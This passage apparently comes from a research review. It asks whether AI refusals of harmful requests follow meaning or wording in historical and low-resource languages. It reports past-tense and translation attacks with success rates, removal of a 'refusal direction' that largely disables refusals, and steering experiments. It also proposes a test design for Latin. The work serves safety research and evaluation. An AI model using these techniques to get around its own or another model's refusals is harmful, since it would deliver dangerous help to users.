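A request in Early Modern English may also lead a model to answer as if it lived in Shakespeare's time. The "Time Travel Engine" of An and colleagues is the most direct study of how models represent a period. It produced the continuous curve from Old to Modern English described earlier, by these steps:

1. The researchers had a model respond to the same tasks as a person from each period would, including the present.
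2. They averaged its internal activations for each period and subtracted the modern average, which gave a direction for each older period.
3. In one version, they combined these directions with others calculated from real historical texts, both prose and verse.
4. They fitted a smooth curve through the periods, so that they could also choose points between them.

A plot of individual responses suggests that the model represents time continuously, because the responses spread along a curved path instead of forming a cluster for each period. The separate fitted curve cannot show this, since it is continuous by construction. But the responses were the model's own imitations of each period, and real historical writing may not follow the same path.

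Adding a historical period's direction to the model's activations changed both the style and the content of its answers to modern questions. When the researchers asked how to live a good life and applied the Early Modern direction, the model replied in Elizabethan spelling with advice to know oneself and seek virtue.

An and colleagues then tried to separate a period's style from its outlook. They compared sentences with the same meaning in different period styles to find the main directions of style. They then removed these from the period direction:

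outlook direction = period direction − its projection onto the style directions.

If the direction still represented the period after style was removed, the model should avoid mentioning people, objects and ideas from later times. The researchers measured this with the future leakage rate, the share of named things in an answer that belong to a later period. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, removing style lowered the average rate slightly, from 19.3 to 16.9 percent, so the direction still seemed to represent the period without the main features of the style. However, leakage rose noticeably for the oldest period. It also generally rose in a Gemma model, in one version from 21.1 to 31.2 percent.

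Style and outlook are therefore at least partly linked, especially for the oldest period. Putting a request into Old English may also introduce an outlook, even when the translator wants to change only the language. Researchers cannot assume that changing the spelling and grammar leaves the model's response otherwise unchanged.

An and colleagues did not measure refusals, so their study does not show that an old outlook weakens them. A medieval voice might make a model more willing to discuss poisons, or less willing to discuss sex. It might also make the model less able to help with a modern crime, because the model would avoid mentioning modern technology. A direct test would apply the period direction to plain modern requests, both harmful and harmless, and compare refusal rates with and without it.

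### Archaic bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that very narrow training can give a model a period voice. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the training examples asked for the name of a bird, and the answers were 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona, even on subjects unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open models.

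Clarke and colleagues found a way to make two open models trained on old bird names answer more often in a nineteenth-century voice. They put the user name Michael before every request answered with an old bird name, and other user names before requests answered with bird names still in use. After training on 600 examples with old bird names alone, Qwen3-8B gave 8.1 percent of its answers to Michael in a nineteenth-century voice. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9 percent, while answers to other users rarely changed. In Gemma-3-4B, the rate reached 77.3 percent.

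They suggest that contrast between training examples explains the result. If every example contains both Michael and an old bird name, the model can learn to use old names for birds in general. If it also sees examples that give other users current names, it can learn to associate the old names with Michael.

By the same reasoning, a model might learn to refuse harmless Latin requests if all the Latin examples in its safety data were harmful. This is an extrapolation, because Clarke and colleagues did not train models on historical languages or measure refusals in this experiment.

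The bird-name results are also weak evidence about prompts written in an archaic style, because they come from fine-tuning, which changes the model itself in a way that a prompt does not. A nineteenth-century persona is not necessarily more compliant, and a model may use old vocabulary while still refusing as it was trained to.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, without safety training. The model did not learn to decline questions beyond its knowledge, even though its internal activity differed for those questions. This finding may not apply to how commercial models refuse harmful requests in Classical Chinese, because the study tested unfamiliar questions rather than harmful ones and commercial models have also had safety training.

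### Framing and missing examples as explanations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion favour a version of the coverage account. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses, so training to refuse spreads across languages more easily than across tenses. To test whether examples would help, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the amount of ordinary conversation in the mixture:

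| Refusals in the training mixture | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The mixture with 2 percent refusals removed about two-thirds of the successes with little increase in over-refusal. Removing nearly all of them raised over-refusal to at least 22 percent. The true over-refusal rate could be higher, because the borderline requests in JBB-Behaviors are commands, not questions about the past. The experiment therefore does not show whether the fine-tuned model would still answer an ordinary history question.

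The coverage account predicts this improvement, but the framing account can also explain it. The new examples may have filled a gap in the safety data, or they may have taught the model that asking about the past does not make a harmful request acceptable.

A training experiment by Klerings and colleagues allows a closer comparison. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B three times: with no safety examples, with safety examples written only as commands, and with safety examples in varied forms. These are some of the attack success rates after ten attempts:

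| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Question, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |

The results in the last two columns support the coverage account. When the safety examples were all commands, past-tense questions succeeded 58 percent of the time. Varied examples cut this to 10 percent. Harmful commands then succeeded more often, perhaps because the model had seen fewer refusals of commands.

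In the first column, with no safety examples, past-tense questions already succeeded 48 points more often than commands. Training on commands widened the gap only to 58 points, so the choice of safety examples cannot explain most of it. The base model may have learned some refusals from web text, or it may have been worse at carrying out commands. In either case, adding examples can close the gap even though a lack of examples did not create it.

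In the commands-only training, the safety examples included no past or future questions, yet the past tense succeeded 58 percent of the time and the future tense 40 percent. If only the number of missing examples mattered, the rates should be similar. The difference supports a form of the framing account, in which models treat questions about the past as more innocent. But the past tense was already 10 points ahead without safety examples, so this account explains at most part of the difference.

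Published training data also fits the coverage account only partly. Klerings and colleagues found that commands made up 59 to 87 percent of the English prompts in the later training of Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3. The safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 had a more even mix of commands and questions, but both models were still sensitive to grammatical form. The researchers attribute this sensitivity to the high proportion of commands in the rest of the data.

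Other ways of presenting a request also change models' decisions, and wording alone does not explain these changes. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models with an introduction that claimed legal authority, such as that of a lawyer or a supreme court. The claim made refusals more common, even when the researchers reworded the introduction. This supports the framing account's premise that models respond to who appears to be asking and why, although here the claim increased refusals. By the same logic, a scholarly setting for a Latin request might make a model more cautious. The coverage account could still explain the result if safety data often pairs false claims of authority with refusals.

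*Same violence, different answer* (2026) is a rare test of framing across languages. It presented models with requests involving coercive control of women, varying the user's stated motive, in nine living languages but no historical ones. In all nine, models resisted more often when the motive was paternalism than when it was affection. In Chinese, for example, the rates were 30 and 19 percent. The effect of motive on resistance was similar across languages, as the framing account predicts, although language did affect other features of the replies.

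Translation can also change a request's tense unintentionally. Classical Chinese verbs do not change form for tense, so a short request may read either as a practical question or as one about how people used to do something. If models tended to take the historical reading, plain translations into Classical Chinese should have shown something like the past-tense effect. GPT-4o complied with 57 percent of past-tense questions on the first attempt, but with only 1 of Xu's 50 plain Classical Chinese requests. The language alone evidently did not make GPT-4o treat those requests as historical questions.

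## How models represent harm across languages

When a model carries out a harmful request in another language, it may have failed to detect the harm, as the meaning account predicts, or detected it and helped anyway, as the coverage account predicts. The model's answer does not show which happened, so researchers examine the activations of open models, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token of a request. They treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular way of changing many of the numbers together.

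### Finding and changing the refusal direction

Most of these studies follow the same recipe. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set at one layer and one token position, and subtract:

*r* = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The direction *r* would then be (4, 0), because the two averages differ only in the first number.

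To remove the direction from an activation *x*, researchers subtract the part of *x* that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*,

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to a length of 1. In the example, removal sets the first number to zero for every request, so later layers can no longer use it to tell the two sets apart. To add the direction, researchers compute *x*′ = *x* + α*r*, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, a typical harmless request at (1, 3) moves to (5, 3), where the harmful ones are.

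*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing the direction largely disabled refusal in chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction made the same models refuse harmless requests.

The subtraction captures any difference between the two sets, including length and subject. Researchers therefore calculate many candidate directions, from different layers and token positions, and keep the one whose removal lowers refusals most. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues cut the refusal rate from 99 to 2 percent by removing the chosen direction. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing two other candidates instead left the refusal rate at 100 and 55 percent.

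### One direction in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues machine-translated English requests into 13 other languages and tested each language with 572 harmful requests. These are some of the compliance rates before any intervention, where compliance means any reply that a classifier did not label as a refusal.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
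| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Removing the English direction raised compliance substantially in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, raising compliance to nearly 90 percent or higher in the other languages. If each language had its own refusal mechanism, removing the German direction would not have affected refusals in Thai.

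Yoruba was the exception. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance in Yoruba only from 58 to 28 percent, while in most other languages compliance fell to zero. A direction calculated from Yoruba requests also had little effect on refusals in most other languages. The refusals that did occur in Yoruba still depended on the shared direction, since removing the English direction raised compliance from 57 to 87 percent.

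Wang and colleagues blame failures outside English on weak separation of harmful from harmless requests. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean clearer groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22, which fits the explanation. But Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although the model refused nearly all the German requests and few of the Yoruba ones. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to its harmful requests forming a compact group. Even so, the score alone evidently predicts refusals poorly.

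To check whether the Yoruba result was peculiar to that language, Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B in three other languages. Before any intervention, the model complied with 25 percent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Removing the English direction eliminated nearly all the refusals in Belarusian, about 80 percent in Bashkir and nearly 90 percent in Tajik. Adding it reduced compliance to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik. In Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, where models rarely refuse, the English direction affects refusals, but adding it restores only some of them.

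Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik requests were of little use, even in their own languages. When Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction while the model processed Bashkir requests, compliance fell from 88 to 72 percent, although it was expected to rise. At the layer that supplied the English direction, the Bashkir and English directions were almost unrelated. They were most alike several layers later, while the Tajik and English directions were most alike several layers earlier. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore miss a signal present elsewhere in the model.

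### How much of the English signal remains in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The study took English requests that a model should not answer and machine-translated them into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and also rewrote each request in terms more natural to local readers.

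For each language, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones. They then compared the result, *r*ₗ, with the English direction, *r*ₑ:

share retained = (*r*ₑ · *r*ₗ) / (*r*ₑ · *r*ₑ) × 100%.

The share is how far harmful requests in the other language shift activations along the English direction, divided by how far harmful requests in English shift them. A share of 100 percent means the shift is as large as in English, zero means no shift, and a negative share means a shift in the opposite direction. For literal Swahili translations in Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 4.7303, compared with 17.3232 for English, so the share was 27.3 percent.

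The share was low both because the two directions differed and because the Swahili difference was shorter than the English one. The cosine similarity between the directions, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.46. The Swahili difference was about 59 percent as long as the English one (0.46 × 0.59 ≈ 0.27).

The results for literal translations, all from layer 16, were:

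| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 shares are below 10 percent, and six are negative. The locally adapted requests gave similar results, including 27.7 percent for Swahili in Llama.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models understand the requests but fail to connect that understanding to refusal. They rely mainly on the finding that the literal and adapted versions shifted activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. However, both calculations subtract the same average activation for harmless prompts. Any difference in subject or style between the harmless and harmful prompts therefore appears in both results and makes them look alike, whether or not the models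 understood the requests.

The models may also have simply misunderstood some of the requests in the paper's examples. Native speakers rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages. In one Swahili example, Mistral offered to help with a crime. The main text describes this as clear understanding without refusal, but according to the appendix, the model failed to understand the literal version and had limited understanding of the adapted one. Qwen guessed that a Twi request was in Wolof and answered in French.

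The measure also has not been tested on a language other than English in which models reliably refuse harmful requests. Oppong and colleagues write that a fair control would need moderate resources and reliable refusals, and that no language meets both conditions for models of this size. Arabic and Thai may come close enough, since Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 6 percent of harmful requests in Arabic and 10 percent in Thai. If Thai also retained less than 10 percent of the English signal, a low share would not indicate a safety failure.

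### The semantic bottleneck

A model that misreads Twi may have no harm to detect. The semantic bottleneck, the middle layer at which inputs group by meaning more than by language, offers a way to see whether a model gives translations of a request a common representation at all. Yang and colleagues located it by running the same requests through a model in several languages and grouping the activations at each layer in two ways. One grouping put together all the requests in a given language. The other put together all the translations of a given request. They calculated a silhouette score for each grouping and defined the bottleneck as the layer where

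silhouette score by meaning − silhouette score by language

is largest.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the score by language was high in the early layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again in the late layers. The score by meaning followed the opposite pattern. Yang and colleagues found similar curves in other models. They interpret this to mean that the early layers process the words of a particular language, the middle layers represent what the request means, and the late layers prepare an answer in a particular language.

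These curves are consistent with a model understanding a harmful request without refusing it, since languages could share meaning in the middle layers while refusal depends on later ones. The clustering scores alone do not show that this happens, because they do not measure refusal. They also do not show that the model has noticed the harm, because a Latin request can be closer to its English counterpart than to other Latin requests even if a poor word choice has hidden its purpose.

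The harm classifier described earlier looks for harm directly. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to its accuracy in Swahili, using the general knowledge scores of Qwen2.5 models in that language:

accuracy = *c*(1 − *a* e^(−*b* × knowledge score)).

The curve accounts for 98.8 percent of the variation, but a close fit is easier to get when the formula has three adjustable constants and a single model family offers few sizes to fit. The general pattern, a rise that levels off, also appeared in Qwen3 models and in other languages. Yang and colleagues based a training method on the bottleneck.

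### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Researchers compute the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, so the result could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

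Zhao and colleagues compared a model's internal representations at two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens that chat systems place after it. At the first position, harmful requests that the model accepted were grouped with other harmful requests. At the second, they were grouped with harmless requests that it accepted. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model represents harm at the end of the request and its decision on whether to refuse at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the directions for harm and refusal.

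In a further experiment, researchers added each direction while asking the model whether a request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". It normally answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The result for the refusal direction has another possible explanation. "No" is the correct answer about a cake, but many refusals also begin with that word. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to this question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words of refusal. The two directions still differ, because the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly", which a direction that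 only encouraged refusals would not have done.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harm signal hardly changed. Refusal therefore seems easier to change than recognition of harm. This supports the coverage account, since a model could learn to recognize harm in many languages during pretraining but learn to refuse in only a few. However, these experiments tested fine-tuning and prompts that get past refusals, not translation.

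*HARC* (2026) also treats harm and refusal as separable directions. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that skip some layers to save computation. Its results show that recognizing harm partway through a model does not guarantee a refusal at the end. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though a classifier had identified them as dangerous at layer 20. In one case, skipping the next layer was enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

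### Whether harm stays readable in low-resource languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) applied this question to translation, testing three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in six low-resource ones. They refused only about 10 percent of harmless requests in those six, so they had not simply lost the ability to respond.

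Aziz and colleagues then calculated a direction from the high-resource languages and scored every request by how far its activation extended along that direction. In the low-resource languages, harmful requests still usually scored higher than harmless ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one when both are chosen at random. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 for most of the 23 languages, including some in which the models rarely refused.

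However, harmful requests scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range in which models normally refuse. Adding the direction restored many refusals, but low-resource languages needed a larger amount. The results in these languages therefore fit the coverage account, in which models represent harm but don't refuse, although the signal is weaker.

A more selective intervention added the direction only to requests that a classifier labelled harmful, after calibration on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. This raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 43.9 to 67.2 percent. In Gemma, 94 percent of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68 percent were requests that the classifier had caught but the model did not refuse, even with the direction added. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84 percent of the harmful requests,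 but 52 percent of all harmful requests were flagged and still not refused.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute that the harm signal survives translation. The harmless requests used by Aziz and colleagues had little in common with the harmful ones, so a classifier could separate them by subject or wording without detecting harm. Balani and Panda trained classifiers on English activations and tested them in other languages twice, first with easily distinguished sets and then with harmful and harmless requests that resemble each other. A harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, shares a verb with a request for help with violence. These are their AUC figures for Qwen2.5-7B:

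| Language | Easily distinguished requests | Similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the classifier did little better than guessing once the requests resembled each other. Bad translation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese requests scored about equally well when translated back into English, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results.

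The size of the fall is less certain because the tests differed in layer as well as wording. For each test, Balani and Panda chose the layer that worked best in English, which was layer 13 for the first and layer 23 of 28 for the second. If Yang and colleagues are right that language becomes more important again in late layers, an English classifier would transfer less well to other languages at layer 23, regardless of wording. Some resemblances between requests also depend on English words and may disappear in translation. Testing the similar requests at the bottleneck would help separate these causes.

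### How far the studies conflict

The titles of the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Oppong and colleagues seem to contradict each other, but English is the only language the studies share. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to languages in which a model already refuses reliably. The four African languages studied by Oppong and colleagues do not clearly meet that condition. Transfer was also poor in Yoruba, the closest case in the study by Wang and colleagues.

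The methods also measure different things. Removing a direction tests whether existing refusals depend on it, while the retained share measures how strongly harmful requests shift activations along it. A model could use one refusal mechanism for all languages even if harmful requests in Hausa barely activated it. Removing the direction would then eliminate the few Hausa refusals, as it did in Bashkir and Tajik, but the retained share would be near zero. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and propose interventions as the next step.

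A closer comparison is possible with Aziz and colleagues, who tested Swahili and Amharic on two of the same models:

| Model and language | Harmful requests refused (Aziz and colleagues) | English signal retained (Oppong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 38.6% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Amharic | 9.8% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 22.9% | −1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4.4% | −1.2% |

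The retained share seems to be related to refusals, since the pair with the most refusals also has the largest share. The relationship is not close, because Qwen refused about five times as many requests in Swahili as in Amharic even though the share was almost the same in both languages.

The two studies do disagree on Amharic. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests usually scored higher than harmless ones along their direction, but Oppong and colleagues' negative shares mean that harmful requests scored lower on average along the English direction. The most likely reason is the choice of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues translated one harmless set into every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from different collections, so their subtraction may partly measure how an Amharic collection differs from an English one. The studies also used different layers, and Oppong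 and colleagues do not specify whether their final token came before or after the chat formatting, which matters if Zhao and colleagues are right.

Neither study covers large models. Oppong and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they note that larger ones may handle more languages well. Their models probably understood the language poorly in many of the tests, as did the small models in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. Results for Twi in a small model are therefore weak evidence about Latin in a large one.

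Belarusian may be a better guide to Latin. It has far less text than Russian but is closely related to it and uses the same script, and its refusal direction closely matched the English one. Latin has a similar relationship to Italian. However, being closely related to another language does not guarantee that refusals will carry over. Tajik is largely intelligible to Persian speakers but uses the Cyrillic script, and the model complied with 92 percent of harmful requests in it.

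### The measurement that would decide the question for Latin

To settle whether refusals follow meaning or wording, researchers would need to measure the harm signal and the refusal signal separately in a model that reads Latin or Sanskrit well. They would calculate a direction for each signal from requests in modern languages, then apply both to plain, faithful translations into Latin or Sanskrit. The harmless requests would have to resemble the harmful ones, or a classifier could tell them apart by subject and wording. Researchers would also need to check separately that the model had understood each request.

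| Harm signal in Latin | Refusal signal in Latin | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About as strong as in English | About as strong as in English | Refusal follows meaning, as the meaning account predicts |
| About as strong as in English | Much weaker | The model registers the harm but has not learned to refuse in Latin, as the coverage account predicts |
| Much weaker, although the model understands the request | Much weaker | Recognition of harm itself depends on the language, which neither account predicts in its simple form |

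The first result would also fit the framing account, and separating it from the meaning account would require disguised requests as well.

Researchers could then test the second and third interpretations by raising the harm signal in Latin to its English level and seeing whether refusals returned. If they did, weak recognition of harm would be the likely cause. If refusals returned only after researchers strengthened the refusal signal, the model would be recognizing the harm but failing to act on it. The Amharic results suggest that, in some models, neither change would restore all the refusals.

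No one appears to have published this measurement for Latin or Sanskrit. An and colleagues' period directions concern historical style and outlook, not harm. The closest work on a historical language is *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, which found a similar gap between an internal signal and behaviour in Classical Chinese, but for unfamiliar questions rather than harmful ones. A first measurement for Latin would need little computing power, since Ivanova added three languages to Wang and colleagues' data and ran all the experiments on a single graphics processor.

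## How to test whether refusals follow meaning

Researchers can examine activations only in open models. For closed models, which include most of the leading ones, they have to compare answers by putting one request to a model in several forms and checking whether it refuses some and answers others. The comparison works only if the forms differ in one respect at a time. Huang and colleagues tested no plain requests in Latin or Sanskrit, Xu tested no harmless requests, and neither study separately measured how well the models understood them.

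### Versions of each request

A sound test begins with a harmful request in plain modern English. Researchers add a modern paraphrase and a literal translation into the historical language. They then write a harmless version of each of the three, using nearly the same words.

| Form | Harmful version | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Modern wording | The baseline refusal rate | Over-refusal in modern English |
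| Modern paraphrase | The effect of ordinary rewording | Over-refusal caused by rewording |
| Literal translation | The effect of the old variety | Whether the model refuses the old variety itself |

The test includes an English paraphrase because any rewording changes some decisions, as Zhou and colleagues found. If a Latin translation changes no more decisions than the paraphrase does, Latin has no special effect. Researchers should also give the model the modern wording a second time to measure how often its decision changes by chance. They should compare Migone's conditional rates with the same baseline.

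How closely the twins match depends on how researchers make them. In *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. The dataset covers ten languages, with about 500 scenarios set in African countries for each. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from an unsafe request and changed as little as possible to make its purpose acceptable. The second method gives closer twins, which matters because Balani and Panda found that loosely matched sets can make a harm signal look stronger than it is.

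Two English requests that differ by only one word may become identical in translation. For example, the Latin word *venenum* can mean a poison, a medicine or a dye. If the two translations would be identical, the translator has to add a word that distinguishes them.

### Checking the translation

Even careful datasets contain bad translations. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate 945 translated requests from MultiJail, whose makers say native speakers translated it. The raters judged 40 translations poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, which together make up 11 percent of the total. One Bengali translation turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming up a car.

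*ROK-FORTRESS* used native Korean speakers as translators, and they checked their translations of requests about particular places and institutions by translating them back into English. For Latin, this check is stronger if the person translating back has not seen the original. One specialist translates the request into Latin, another reads only the Latin and writes down the request in English, and a third person compares that version with the original.

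Requests that contain modern terms need a further control, because a translator may replace those terms with descriptions. For example, a Latin version of the harmless question "How do I reset the password on my phone?" might literally mean "How do I change the secret word of my speaking device?" Researchers can also give the model the literal English version. If a harmful request paraphrased this way gets an answer as often in English as in Latin, the model failed to refuse because the modern term was missing, not because the request was in Latin.

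Requests written in the old language from the start avoid translation, but they have no English counterparts with the same meaning, so they cannot show whether a model makes the same decision in both languages. *BABELSAFE* used this approach in 13 living language settings to cover local laws and customs.

### Crossing language with framing

The test also needs to compare plain and framed requests in both English and Latin, as described earlier. Researchers should choose the framing in advance, use the same one for every request and not adjust it to any model. With three wordings, a harmless twin for each, and plain and framed versions of them all, each request has 12 versions, so a set of 200 requests becomes 2,400 prompts.

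*ROK-FORTRESS* uses a similar design, but crosses language with national setting instead of historical framing. Of its 1,235 harmful requests, 670 exist in four versions, which combine each language (English or Korean) with each setting (American or Korean institutions and places). Each also has a harmless counterpart. The researchers scored 14 models from 0 to 100 on how much harmful content they gave and how serious it was.

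Most of these requests used tactics meant to get past refusals. On those that did, switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. In two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the effect of language was 7 to 8 points smaller when the setting was also Korean. No other model showed a significant interaction between language and setting after the researchers corrected for making 14 comparisons.

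The researchers then removed the tactics and asked for the same things directly. On average, compliance was only 0.9 points lower in Korean than in English, but the effect differed between groups of models. Korean lowered compliance by 4.5 points in the closed models from American companies and raised it by 6.0 points in the five open models from outside Korea. The two experiments used different measures, so the sizes of their effects are not strictly comparable, but the effect in the open models clearly changed direction. For those models, a study would have found Korean safer than English if it used only disguised requests, and more dangerous if it used only direct ones.

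The researchers think this happened because red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) had refined the original prompts on mainly American models, and the prompts lost some of their effect in translation. A framing developed in English and then translated into Latin could weaken in the same way, which is another reason to use a simple, fixed framing.

### Whether the model understood

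Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for answers that fail to help only because they are incomplete, irrelevant or badly written. They scored the linguistic quality of answers to the same prompts in English and ten African languages from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99.0 in English and 86.2 in the African languages, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.1 and 8.4. An answer with a score as low as 8.4 can look safe simply because it is too badly written to use.

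Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem in the answers of Grok, xAI's model family. They had another model label each answer as genuine or as a sign that Grok had not understood the language. It labelled about 2.2 percent of the Javanese, Swahili and Bengali answers combined as misunderstandings, and removing them changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point. It also labelled 0.6 percent of the English answers as misunderstandings, which gives an idea of its error rate, since Grok certainly reads English.

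This audit takes little effort, but it detects confusion only when the response shows it. Its instructions count any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, even though a model might refuse because it recognized one alarming word and couldn't understand the rest of the sentence. That is a real possibility in Latin, where many words resemble English ones.

A separate comprehension check avoids the problem. In a new conversation, researchers show the model the Latin request and ask which of four English summaries matches it. A model that understands nothing will be right a quarter of the time, so the share of requests it really understands is roughly

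*u* = (share correct − 0.25) / 0.75.

A model that chose correctly for 92.5 percent of the requests would have understood about 90 percent of them. Researchers can judge individual requests by asking two such questions about each, which cuts the chance of passing both by luck to one in 16. If the model declines to choose a summary of something harmful, they can run the check on the harmless twin, which has nearly the same words.

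Researchers can then sort each answer in this order:

1. If the answer gives practical help with the harmful purpose, it is harmful help.
2. If it does not, and the model failed the comprehension check, it is a failure to understand, even if the model said no.
3. If the model passed the check and declined, it is an informed refusal.
4. If the model passed the check and went along with the request but gave nothing useful, it is empty compliance.

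### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers put 200 harmful requests to a model in modern English and in an old variety.

| Answer | Modern English | Old variety |
|---|---|---|
| Informed refusal | 190 | 150 |
| Failure to understand | 0 | 20 |
| Empty compliance | 0 | 12 |
| Harmful help | 10 | 18 |

From English to the old variety, the share of answers that are not refusals rises from 5 to 25 percent, while the share that give harmful help rises from 5 to 9 percent. A study that reported only refusals would make the old variety look five times as dangerous as English, even though the model gives harmful help less than twice as often.

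The 4-point figure is the better measure of present danger, but it is less useful for understanding how the model decides. Among the 180 requests that the model did not misread, it refused 150, or 83 percent. If it refused about 95 percent of the same 180 in English, its refusal rate fell by about 12 points even on requests it understood. A later model that writes or reasons better could give harmful answers in place of the 12 empty ones.

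Refusals of the harmless twins also affect the result. Suppose the model refused 6 of the 200 twins in modern English and 30 in the old variety. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests would then be 92 points (95 − 3) in modern English but 60 (75 − 15) in the old variety. Some of the 150 refusals of harmful requests in the old variety would probably be reactions to the variety itself, so the model would be following meaning less well than those refusals alone suggest.

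Whether the rise from 10 to 18 harmful answers could be chance depends on which requests they were. The coin-toss reasoning used earlier for Xu's results, known as the McNemar test, gives these probabilities for four ways in which the harmful answers could overlap:

| Harmful help in both forms | Only in modern English | Only in the old variety | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
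| 10 | 0 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 15% |
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 18% |

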